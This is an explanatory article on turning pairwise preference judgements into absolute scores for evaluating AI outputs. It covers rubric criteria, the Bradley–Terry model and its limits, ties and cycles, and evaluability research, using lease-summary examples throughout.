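# From pairwise preferences to absolute scores: when the criteria for comparing two outputs also work for judging one

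## Comparing two outputs and scoring one

People who build AI systems often need to know how good a generated text is, but most text has no answer key. They therefore use a judge, which is a person or an AI model that evaluates outputs. An output is one response, such as a text or a program, that a system generates for a prompt. In a pairwise judgement, the judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one output alone and gives it a number, called a pointwise score or absolute score.

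A model judge is a judge that is itself an AI model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described both forms when they studied whether language models could stand in for human evaluators. They found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. A short prompt for a pairwise judgement might read:

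> Below are a lease and two summaries of it, A and B. Consider accuracy, completeness and clarity. Which summary is better? Answer "A", "B" or "tie".

And for a pointwise score:

> Below are a lease and one summary of it. Consider accuracy, completeness and clarity. How good is the summary, from 1 to 5?

A criterion is one quality that the judge is told to look at, such as accuracy, completeness or clarity. A rubric is a list of criteria, with any levels and weights used to turn them into a score. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to grade essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements.

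### Two summaries of a lease

Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of an office lease in under 200 words. The lease runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2031, and the tenant can end it early with six months' notice. Summary A is accurate, but its 60 words cover only the rent, both dates and the notice period. Summary B takes 190 words and also covers repairs, subletting, the service charge and the rent review, but it gives the end year as 2030. A tenant who relied on it would plan to move out a year early.

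Someone choosing between the two might work from this list:

- the dates are correct
- the summary states the notice period
- it is under 200 words
- it is thorough
- it is clearer than the other summary

To get a score out of such a list, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met and adds up the weights of those that the output meets. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

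$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $z_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. Leave out the fifth criterion for now, since a judge who sees only one summary has no "other" to compare it with. Give correct dates a weight of 3 and the remaining three criteria a weight of 1 each. Summary A meets everything except thoroughness and scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Summary B fails on the dates and scores 3/6, or 0.5.

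Choosing the summary with the higher pointwise score gives an induced preference, in this case for A. This preference depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, both summaries score 3/4 and tie. If the weight of 3 goes to thoroughness instead of the dates, B wins.

Xie and colleagues point out that anyone can compute which output wins from the marks on each criterion, but nobody can recover the marks from the fact that A won. A could have beaten B even if A had a wrong date too.

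A preference inferred from two scores may also differ from the one the same judge would give directly. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a model judge that scores one output 5 and another 4 but does not reliably pick the first when comparing them side by side.

### Why people collect comparisons

The main reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that comparisons are easier to make consistently. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from human feedback, used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The paper also tested whether comparisons made better training data. They worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The scores in that test were true rewards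 from the simulator, so human inconsistency did not affect the results.

Comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, perhaps because the judge has no scale to learn or remember. A judge who scores the fortieth summary of the day has to remember what a 3 meant for the first, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) cites evidence that this internal scale drifts over time and biases the scores.

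The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they put a value on one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to him. For the study, practising attorneys judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, both by comparing two outputs and by scoring one, and made about 1,500 judgements of each kind. Comparing took less than half as long as scoring.

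Comparisons also tend to produce more agreement between judges than ratings do. The cleanest measurement comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied paintings rather than text and had the same experts rate and compare the same Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Each expert's ranking drew on 612 judgements when it came from comparisons and only 50 when it came from ratings. This could have favoured comparisons, but the paper reports that their advantage held when the number of judgements was equalised.

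Model judges also seem to benefit from comparing outputs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) found that models came up with new criteria more easily when given two outputs to contrast than when given one.

Comparisons also have problems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes pairwise preference as the protocol most of the field uses with model judges, and reports that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first than when it came second. The standard remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used, is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both answers agree. This doubles the number of judgments, which already grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs per prompt, and a hundred make 4,950.

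### Why they want scores as well

Evaluators sometimes have only one output to judge, or need a finer scale than "better" and "worse". *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives these as reasons to study pointwise scoring.

The better of two outputs may still not be good enough. A lease summary with one wrong date can beat a summary with two, so a company that sends these summaries to tenants needs a pass mark to decide whether each one is fit to send. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes setups in which the combined scores from several graders must reach a threshold. It also recommends regression tests, in which a team reruns tasks the system already handles after every change. The pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means that something has broken. A win rate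 against last month's version would show this less directly, because it moves when either version changes.

Scores may also allow comparisons across prompts. For example, a team may want to know whether its system handles leases worse than employment contracts, even though it makes no sense to ask whether a summary of a lease is a better answer than a summary of an employment contract.

Reinforcement learning also needs a number, called a reward, for each output the model writes during training. The training algorithm then makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, which is trained, usually on pairwise judgements, to score an output. Liu and Wang (2026) note in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that a pairwise judge does not give a single output a value, which makes it awkward as a source of rewards.

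The last reason is diagnosis. A zero for correct dates shows the author of summary B which sentence to fix, while "B lost" does not. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), on grading students' mathematics, lists educational feedback among the uses that call for absolute judgements. A student wants to know which step went wrong, and a grader needs to know this to give partial credit.

### The assumption and its three parts

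Many teams collect comparisons but also need scores, and they use the same criteria for both. They assume that a criterion a judge uses to say "A is better than B" also works, unchanged, for saying "A is a 4 out of 5".

In an early example, Zheng and colleagues published prompts that list the same six factors for both kinds of judgement: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The pairwise prompt ends with a choice between A, B and a tie, while the pointwise prompt ends with a rating from 1 to 10, without describing what a 4 or a 7 looks like.

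Rezaei and colleagues assume in training that criteria for comparing two outputs also work for judging one. Their method shows a model two outputs, has it list the differences, and turns those into new criteria with whole-number weights. A second model then checks each output on its own against the whole list, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) take the assumption furthest in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*. They convert a rubric into a small program of criteria and combining rules, fixed before the judge sees any output, and use the same program to score one output or to choose between two. They caution that scores are comparable only within the same program, so a score under one prompt's rubric can't be directly compared with a score under another's.

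The assumption combines three claims, and each can fail without the others:

1. The criterion has a meaning for one output.
2. Its weight is the same in scoring as it was in comparing.
3. Its levels are fixed, so that a given quality of output always earns the same mark.

"Clearer than the other summary" fails on the first claim, and the rest of the lease list needs checking item by item. Conversely, a good criterion for judging one output may never come up in a comparison. Both lease summaries state the notice period and stay under 200 words, so a list built only from differences between A and B would leave out both criteria. A third summary that omitted the notice period would then not be marked down. Liu and Wang object that rubrics drawn from observed outputs can miss requirements that every output in the sample meets, or that every one violates. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from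 Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes the same problem in a classroom, where a teacher draws up a rubric from the first few essays, discovers halfway through the pile that grammar matters too, and has to go back and regrade.

The claim about weights is easy to overlook because a judge can compare two outputs without stating any weights. If A and B differ mainly in one date and in how much they cover, the judge weighs those two differences against each other and ignores the rest. A score needs a weight for every criterion, including those on which A and B were equal. Even "under 200 words", which has a clear meaning and cut-off, could matter a great deal when comparing outputs and almost not at all when scoring one, or the reverse.

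Comparisons help least with setting fixed score levels. People can agree that B is more thorough than A and still disagree about whether B deserves a 3 or a 5. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) states the reason more formally: pairwise data determine an order but not a zero point or a scale. Arnaudo and colleagues find criteria through comparisons, but warn that before new items can be scored one at a time, someone must specify exactly how to score each criterion, which may take human knowledge of the material.

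This problem is probably worst for vague criteria. Xie and colleagues manually rechecked GPT-4o's criterion-by-criterion marks for 100 outputs. They agreed with 90.9% of the marks, after weighting, and the disagreements were concentrated in qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity rather than in facts or hard constraints. On the lease list, thoroughness seems the most likely to cause such disagreements.

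*CriterAlign* (2026) tests two ways of using a rubric to predict which of two pieces of code people prefer. With an existing rubric method called RRD, accuracy was 55.0% at best when the judge scored each candidate separately on each criterion, and rose to 61.8% when the judge compared the two candidates on each criterion. A judge with no rubric reached 60.4%, so the rubric helped slightly when the judge compared candidates but lowered accuracy when it scored them separately. The target was itself a pairwise preference, which favours comparing, and the result might differ against a standard that does not come from comparisons. Even so, it is reason enough to check whether criteria that work for comparing two outputs also work for scoring one.

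The checking suggests an order of work for someone who has a stock of comparisons and needs a scorer. The first step is to establish what the comparisons determine about a score. People usually study this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. The next step is to find the criteria that carry over, meaning that a judge can apply them to one output alone and they still order outputs as they did in comparisons. Those criteria need weights, and the total needs a scale, which has to come from anchors: outputs, criteria or human grades of known level. It then makes sense to train a scorer, although many teams go straight to this step from the raw comparisons. The last step is to check the preferences implied by the scorer's scores against direct ones and, where they disagree, to find out which is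 right.

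## What comparisons determine about a score and what they leave open

Comparisons produce a list of wins and losses, but a scorer has to produce numbers. Most people convert these results into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

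### From win rates to scores

The model gives every output a positive strength $\gamma$, which Zermelo called its playing strength. The chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three times out of four. Now let each output's score $s$ be the logarithm of its strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\gamma_A$ gives the usual form for AI outputs:

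$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe conditions under which human verdicts would follow this curve. Each output has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to each output's score, and the annotator picks the output with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the verdicts follow the curve exactly. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's older model, whose curve has a very similar shape.

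Running the formula backwards turns a win rate into a gap:

$$s_A - s_B = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

The right-hand side is called the log odds. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is log 3, or 1.10. If B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. The gap between A and C must then be log 3 + log 1.5 = log 4.5, or 1.50, which means odds of 4.5 to 1. So the model predicts that A beats C 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

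Training finds the scores that best fit the verdicts. For each comparison, the current scores give some probability to the output that actually won. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all $N$ comparisons:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum \log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$$

Suppose A won 75 of 100 comparisons with B. Equal scores give an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.10 lowers it to 0.56, but a gap of 2 raises it to 0.63 because it makes A's 25 defeats less probable. The loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one.

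A leaderboard of AI systems can estimate each system's score directly because each system appears in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 systems and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per system. In reward model data, each output typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model is therefore a neural network that computes a score from the prompt and the output, and training minimizes the same loss by adjusting the network instead of a list of scores.

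### No zero and no pass mark

Adding 10 to the scores of A, B and C leaves every gap unchanged, and therefore every predicted win rate and the loss. The same is true of any constant $c$:

$$\sigma\big((s_A + c) - (s_B + c)\big) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an added constant, which can differ for every prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) also notes that the data determine scores only up to such a shift.

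To get definite numbers, statisticians add a convention. Fang and colleagues describe two common ones, setting one chosen output's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. With C set to zero, A, B and C score 1.50, 0.41 and 0. With the sum set to zero, they score 0.87, −0.23 and −0.64. A team that accepts any output scoring zero or more would accept all three under the first convention but only A under the second, even though the verdicts are the same.

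The problem also arises in schools, where teachers grade by comparative judgement, repeatedly picking the better of two pieces of student work. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model turns these judgements into a ranking, but someone still has to set the pass mark.

Suppose A, B and C are summaries of an office lease. All three get the dates right and differ only in coverage and style. For a second prompt, the judges compare D, E and F, which summarize another lease. These all give the wrong end date, and they also differ in coverage and style. D beats E 75% of the time and E beats F 60% of the time, the same win rates as A over B and B over C.

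| First lease, all dates correct | Second lease, all end dates wrong | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | 1.50 |
| B | E | 0.41 |
| C | F | 0 |

Any pass mark that accepts A also accepts D, although a tenant who relied on D would move out on the wrong day. The judges might all have noticed the wrong dates, but they had no way to report them because every option was wrong in the same way.

A neural network might do better than this table. If it has learned from other leases that correct dates win, it may give D, E and F lower scores than A, B and C. But the loss includes no comparisons between the two groups, so it would not penalise a network that did the reverse. Sun and colleagues also consider comparing outputs from different prompts. Such comparisons would link the two groups, but the same constant could still be added to every score without changing the loss.

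A single reward is therefore not the probability that an output is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating it as one and recommends a separate calibration step wherever a system needs real probabilities, for example to decide whether an output is safe to release. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the same reason why it is hard to set a trustworthy acceptance threshold on Bradley–Terry rewards. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scale, so it has to come from another source, such as human grades or outputs of known quality.

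### The spread depends on the judge

The gaps have no fixed unit either. Suppose a second panel judges A, B and C and sees the same differences in quality, but is twice as decisive, perhaps because its members read more carefully. Its gaps are twice as large:

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 75% | 60% | 82% | 1.50, 0.41, 0 |
| Second panel | 90% | 69% | 95% | 3.01, 0.81, 0 |

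Someone who saw only the second row might conclude that the outputs were further apart. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, the annotators' biases can have a scale $b$, and the win probability becomes $\sigma((s_A - s_B)/b)$. Win rates therefore determine only the ratio of the score gap to $b$, and doubling both leaves the win probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about scores that are weighted sums of several rewards. Multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

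People do differ this much, at least on simple perceptual tasks. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. One step of true difference raised the log odds of picking the better bar by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive, who would therefore pick it about 61% and 94% of the time, respectively.

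When several judges compare the same outputs, we can estimate how decisive each judge is relative to the others. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does this for model judges by giving each one a multiplier on the score gaps. The multipliers have no absolute unit, and a high one shows only that a judge's verdicts follow the fitted ranking closely, not that they are right.

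The two panels show the outputs in the same order, with gaps of the same relative size. In both, A's lead over B is 2.7 times B's lead over C. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is what comparisons establish about the outputs to one prompt, and it is more than enough for some purposes. Sun and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several outputs requires only a score that ranks them correctly.

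Even relative gaps can mislead if judges find some differences harder to see than others. Xing distinguishes two reasons a pair can be hard to judge: the outputs may be close in value, or the important difference may be hidden. A lease summary that gives the end date as 2030 instead of 2031 contains a serious error, but judges who don't check the lease may split evenly between that summary and one without the error. The Bradley–Terry model would then give the two summaries equal scores. More verdicts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

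How long people take to decide might help separate the two cases. In the experiment with the bars, a single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. It's unclear whether this would work for long texts, where reading time may obscure the difference.

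### From scores to preferences, but not back

As Xie and colleagues observed, the marks on a rubric determine which output wins, but a win does not reveal the marks. To see how much it leaves open, take the lease rubric again, with a weight of 3 for correct dates and 1 for each of the other criteria, and consider two cases:

| | Dates correct (3) | Notice period (1) | Under 200 words (1) | Thorough (1) | Score |
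|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, A | yes | yes | yes | no | 5/6 |
| Case 1, B | no | yes | yes | yes | 3/6 |
| Case 2, A | no | yes | yes | no | 2/6 |
| Case 2, B | no | no | no | no | 0 |

A wins both times by the same margin, 2/6, but in the first case it is a good summary with thin coverage and in the second it is unusable. Someone who knew the exact margin still could not tell whether A had the right dates.

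These cases are not unusual. With four yes-or-no criteria, there are 256 ways to mark two summaries. A wins in 107 of them, and in 22 of those 107 it has a wrong date.

Zhao gives a medical example in which a rater prefers a cautious answer that states its uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The verdict does not show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the rater would choose. A reward model has to infer this from many other comparisons, and Zhao notes that its inferences are underdetermined wherever the data are sparse.

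A team that wants to reuse its comparisons therefore has to go back to the outputs and mark them on each criterion.

### When no single score fits

The examples so far have assumed that some set of scores reproduces the win rates. This assumption can fail, most obviously when preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A would then need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. If the preferred output in each pair wins 60% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

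A judge can produce a cycle while applying sensible criteria consistently. Suppose three summaries get these marks out of 3:

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A judge who prefers whichever of two summaries is better on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when all three have the same total marks. Both methods use the same criteria and marks, but counting criteria ignores how much better one summary is on each. A rule that gives each output one number and prefers the higher number can't produce such a cycle, so it can't reproduce this judge's preferences.

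Win rates can also be impossible to fit with scores even when there is no cycle in who wins. Xing shows that exact scores exist only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the earlier example, the log odds are 1.10 from A to B, 0.41 from B to C, and −1.50 from C back to A, which add up to zero allowing for rounding. If A beat C 60% of the time instead of 82%, the loop would add up to 1.10. The order would still be A, B, C, but no set of scores would give all three win rates.

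This can happen when attention varies between pairs, and it may even put the fitted scores in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. Judges find the difference between B and C easy to see and the others hard. One version of the example has these win rates:

- A beats B 60% of the time
- A beats C 60% of the time
- B beats C 88% of the time

The majority is right about every pair. But if the judges compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons in total and B wins 128. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts B first.

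The result also depends on which comparisons people collect. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit exactly, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the judges in this example had compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs, the same win rates would have given A the highest score.

A similar problem arises when a judge's assessment of an output depends on the alternative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation that the model gives an output the same reward whatever the alternative was, whereas real judges may assess it differently. For example, a summary that gives the end year as 2030 looks suspicious beside one that gives 2031, because the contradiction prompts the judge to check the lease. The same summary may look fine beside one that omits the date. The criterion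 "The dates are correct" then counts heavily in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second, though the summary has not changed.

Some evidence suggests that real preferences don't fit a single score. Xing tested 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The mismatch around loops of compared models was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008), which rules out any single score per model as an exact account of the votes. But the mismatch was small, and pooling different prompts and voters could have caused it, so the result is weak evidence about how one person judges answers to one prompt.

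Model judges produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found more of them when the systems being compared were close in performance. Some model judges give a probability that A is better instead of just a winner. The probabilities for A over B, B over C and C over A can be inconsistent with each other even when the winners don't form a cycle. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that for some judges, fitting the scores to the winners alone worked better than using the probabilities.

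Ties are a more routine problem, because the basic model doesn't allow them. Fang and colleagues list extensions that do, such as the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, but many teams instead drop ties or count each as half a win for both sides. This choice can change the scores a lot. Suppose A wins 45 of 100 comparisons with B, loses 15 and ties 40. If ties are dropped, A's win rate is 75% and the score gap is 1.10. If they count as half wins, the win rate is 65% and the gap is 0.62. Xing's result is also sensitive to this choice, with the p-value rising to 0.06 when ties count as half wins.

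Researchers disagree about what a tie means. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena were more common between models with similar win rates, which supports treating ties as a sign of equal quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between two models' overall ratings barely predicted ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, and ignoring ties when updating ratings improved predictions by 1–3%. The two papers measured the closeness of models differently, which may explain part of the conflict.

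If Tang and colleagues are right, a tie on an easy prompt often means that both outputs are good. Such a tie would be evidence about absolute quality, but in the Bradley–Terry model it can count only as evidence that the two outputs are equal.

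## Checking which criteria can be applied to a single output

Some criteria for comparing two outputs work unchanged when a team scores the same outputs one at a time. Others become meaningless without a second output, or mean something different to each judge. Asking what a judge needs to see or already know to apply a criterion helps distinguish these cases.

### Four kinds of criterion

Some criteria depend only on the output being judged, such as whether a lease summary states the notice period. These criteria also work for scoring a single output, as long as the judge actually checks them. A judge comparing two summaries with different end dates has a reason to look at the lease, but a judge with only one summary doesn't get that prompt. Including the correct answer in the criterion ("gives the end date as 28 February 2031") makes the check easy.

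Other criteria are a matter of degree, but an experienced judge already knows the standard. Someone who has taught twelve-year-olds for years can say whether a text is too hard for them without seeing a second text. These criteria also work for a single output, but the team should write the standard down for judges who don't know it.

Most people have no standard for how thorough a summary should be. They can tell which of two lease summaries is more thorough, but not whether covering eight terms is good. Criteria like this tend to work poorly for judging a single output. The team can rewrite them by supplying the missing standard or by breaking the quality into facts about the output.

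Finally, some criteria compare two outputs, such as "clearer than the other summary" or "adds something the other one lacks". A judge can't apply these to a single output, so the team has to work out which property made the winner clearer and describe that property instead.

Whether a criterion can be applied to a single output depends on the judge as well as the wording. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. People who know the test can tell whether 610 is a good score, but most other people can't, even though the number is precise. Similarly, a property lawyer may have a firm standard for thoroughness that a tenant lacks.

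### Why some qualities count for more side by side

If a quality is hard to judge alone, a judge who sees only one output may give it little weight, however much it matters in comparisons. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, demonstrated this with 116 students, who imagined that they were looking for a second-hand music dictionary and had $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and put a price on each, while the rest saw and priced only one. The essay site Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

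| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw one | $24 | $20 |

Students valued the larger dictionary at $8 more than the smaller one when they saw both, but at $4 less when each student saw only one. Hsee suggests that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries therefore had a large effect on students who could compare the dictionaries but little effect on those who saw only one. The $4 difference is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.001).

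Hsee and colleagues then tested what makes a quality hard to judge. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score in an unfamiliar exam. All the students knew that higher scores were better. Some also knew that the average was 1,250, and others knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best was 1,400. Each student rated one applicant:

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
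|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew only the direction rated the best possible score 0.7 points higher than the worst. Those who knew the average distinguished applicants above it from applicants below it, but did not reliably distinguish applicants within either group. Only the students who knew the range told all four scores apart. A judge asked to rate thoroughness "from 1 to 5", with no description of any level, is in much the same position as the students in the top row.

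Giving people the usual range of a measure can also make the two kinds of judgement agree. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD players, one with better sound and the other with room for more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion rating, 0.003% for the better player and 0.01% for the other, which means little to most people. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204), but students who saw only one offered more if it was the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). Other students also read one sentence saying that most players have ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%. They offered more for the better sound whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

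A range may not help with another reversal, which happens when the added items are good but not very good. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia (2018) asked law professors to judge candidates for academic jobs. Adding some middle-tier publications to a CV with a top-tier one lowered the professors' opinion of a candidate they judged alone, but raised it when they compared that candidate with another. Across four studies, people seemed to average the good points when they saw one option and add them up when they saw two. Hsee (1998) found a similar reversal with dinnerware. People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more than a larger set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

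The same thing could happen to a lease summary that covers the rent and the end date and then adds a correct but minor point about bicycle storage. A judge forming a general impression might mark it down, even though the point would help it in a comparison. Scoring with a checklist avoids this, because an extra item can raise the count but can't lower it. If the team wants to discourage minor points, it can set a word limit.

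These experiments all tested people, and model judges may differ. A model has read many summaries, so it might have a usable standard for thoroughness where a student has none. The exam experiment would be easy to repeat with a model judge by having it score outputs one at a time, with and without a stated range, and checking whether the range spreads the scores out. The reversals also don't show which judgement is better, and Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the findings leave open whether either way of judging is reliable.

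### Testing and rewriting a list

A team can test each criterion as follows, using a sample of outputs that resembles those it will later score.

1. Give a judge the criterion, the prompt and one output. If the judge can't apply the criterion without a second output, it is a relation and needs rewriting before the test continues.
2. Ask the judge to describe a poor, an ordinary and an excellent level of the quality. Hsee used an even simpler question in an experiment on hiring programmers, asking people on a scale from 1 to 4 whether they had any idea how good a given value was. A candidate's grade average got 3.7 and experience with an unfamiliar programming language got 2.1.
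3. Have some judges mark the outputs one at a time on this criterion alone, and have others compare pairs of the same outputs on the same criterion.
4. Check whether the separate marks put the outputs in the same order as the comparisons.

The two groups in step 3 should contain different people because, as Hsee and colleagues note, a judge who marks one output after another may remember the earlier ones and compare them anyway. With a model judge, starting a new conversation for each output should be enough to prevent this.

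Suppose judges choose the more thorough summary in each of 50 pairs of lease summaries, and each summary also gets a mark on its own. The chosen summary has the higher mark in 22 pairs, the same mark in 20 and the lower mark in 8. The ties may only mean that the scale is too coarse. The 8 reversals are more worrying because they suggest that "thorough" means something different when a judge sees only one summary. Before rewriting the criterion, the team should have a second group compare the same pairs. If the two groups also disagree on 8 pairs, the problem is the criterion's vagueness, not the change from two outputs to one.

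Here is the lease list, sorted and rewritten:

| Original criterion | Kind | Carries over? | Version for one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dates are correct | Fact | Yes, if the judge checks the lease | Gives the start as 1 March 2026 and the end as 28 February 2031 |
| It states the notice period | Fact | Yes | Says that the tenant can end the lease early with six months' notice |
| It is under 200 words | Fact | Yes | Unchanged, but leave the counting to software |
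| It is thorough | Degree, no known standard | Poorly | Number covered out of six terms: rent, repairs, subletting, service charge, rent review, deposit |
| It is clearer than the other summary | Relation | No | A reader with no legal training can answer three set questions from the summary alone |

The six terms set a known standard for thoroughness, so a summary can be scored by how many it covers. Summary A covers only the rent and gets 1 out of 6, while summary B gets 5. The dates and the notice period are not among the six because they have their own criteria and would otherwise count twice.

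Neither summary mentions the deposit, so a list based only on A and B would have missed it. It is safer to write the list from the lease and the tenant's needs before reading any summaries.

A summary might meet the new clarity criterion by answering all three questions and still be tiresome to read, which a judge would probably notice when comparing it with a better one. Running the test again would show how much this matters. The new criterion is good enough if the summaries that pass are also the ones judges find clearer in comparisons. Otherwise, the team has not yet found the property the judges were responding to. The team should drop a relation such as "adds something the other one lacks" from the scoring list, because it has no equivalent for a single output.

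### What happened when a model applied its own criteria to code

*CriterAlign* found that criteria helped a judge compare two programs but not score them one at a time. It used 3,785 pairs of programs, most labelled with a human's choice between the two and some labelled as ties. The requests include websites, games and diagrams, so appearance often matters as well as correctness. The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read screenshots as well as code. Models also write the criteria for each request.

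| Method | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Generated criteria, each program marked separately | 47.5–55.0% |
| Direct comparison without criteria | 60.4% |
| Same method as the best separate marking, but comparing the programs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Full *CriterAlign* system | 66.3% |

People chose the first program in 45.0% of the pairs, so a judge that always answered "A" would have agreed with them about as often as the weakest version of separate marking did.

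More of the loss seems to have come from the marking than from adding up the marks. In some versions, the judge still marked each program separately, but a model then compared the pair and chose between them, replacing the weighted total. These versions reached 53.3% at most. Part of the problem may be that each mark was only a yes or no. If two web pages both count as "visually appealing", the marks don't show whether people would find one much more attractive.

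The pattern is the same on a second set of web development tasks, with 61.1% for marking each output separately, 65.0% for comparing the two directly and 68.0% for comparing them on each criterion.

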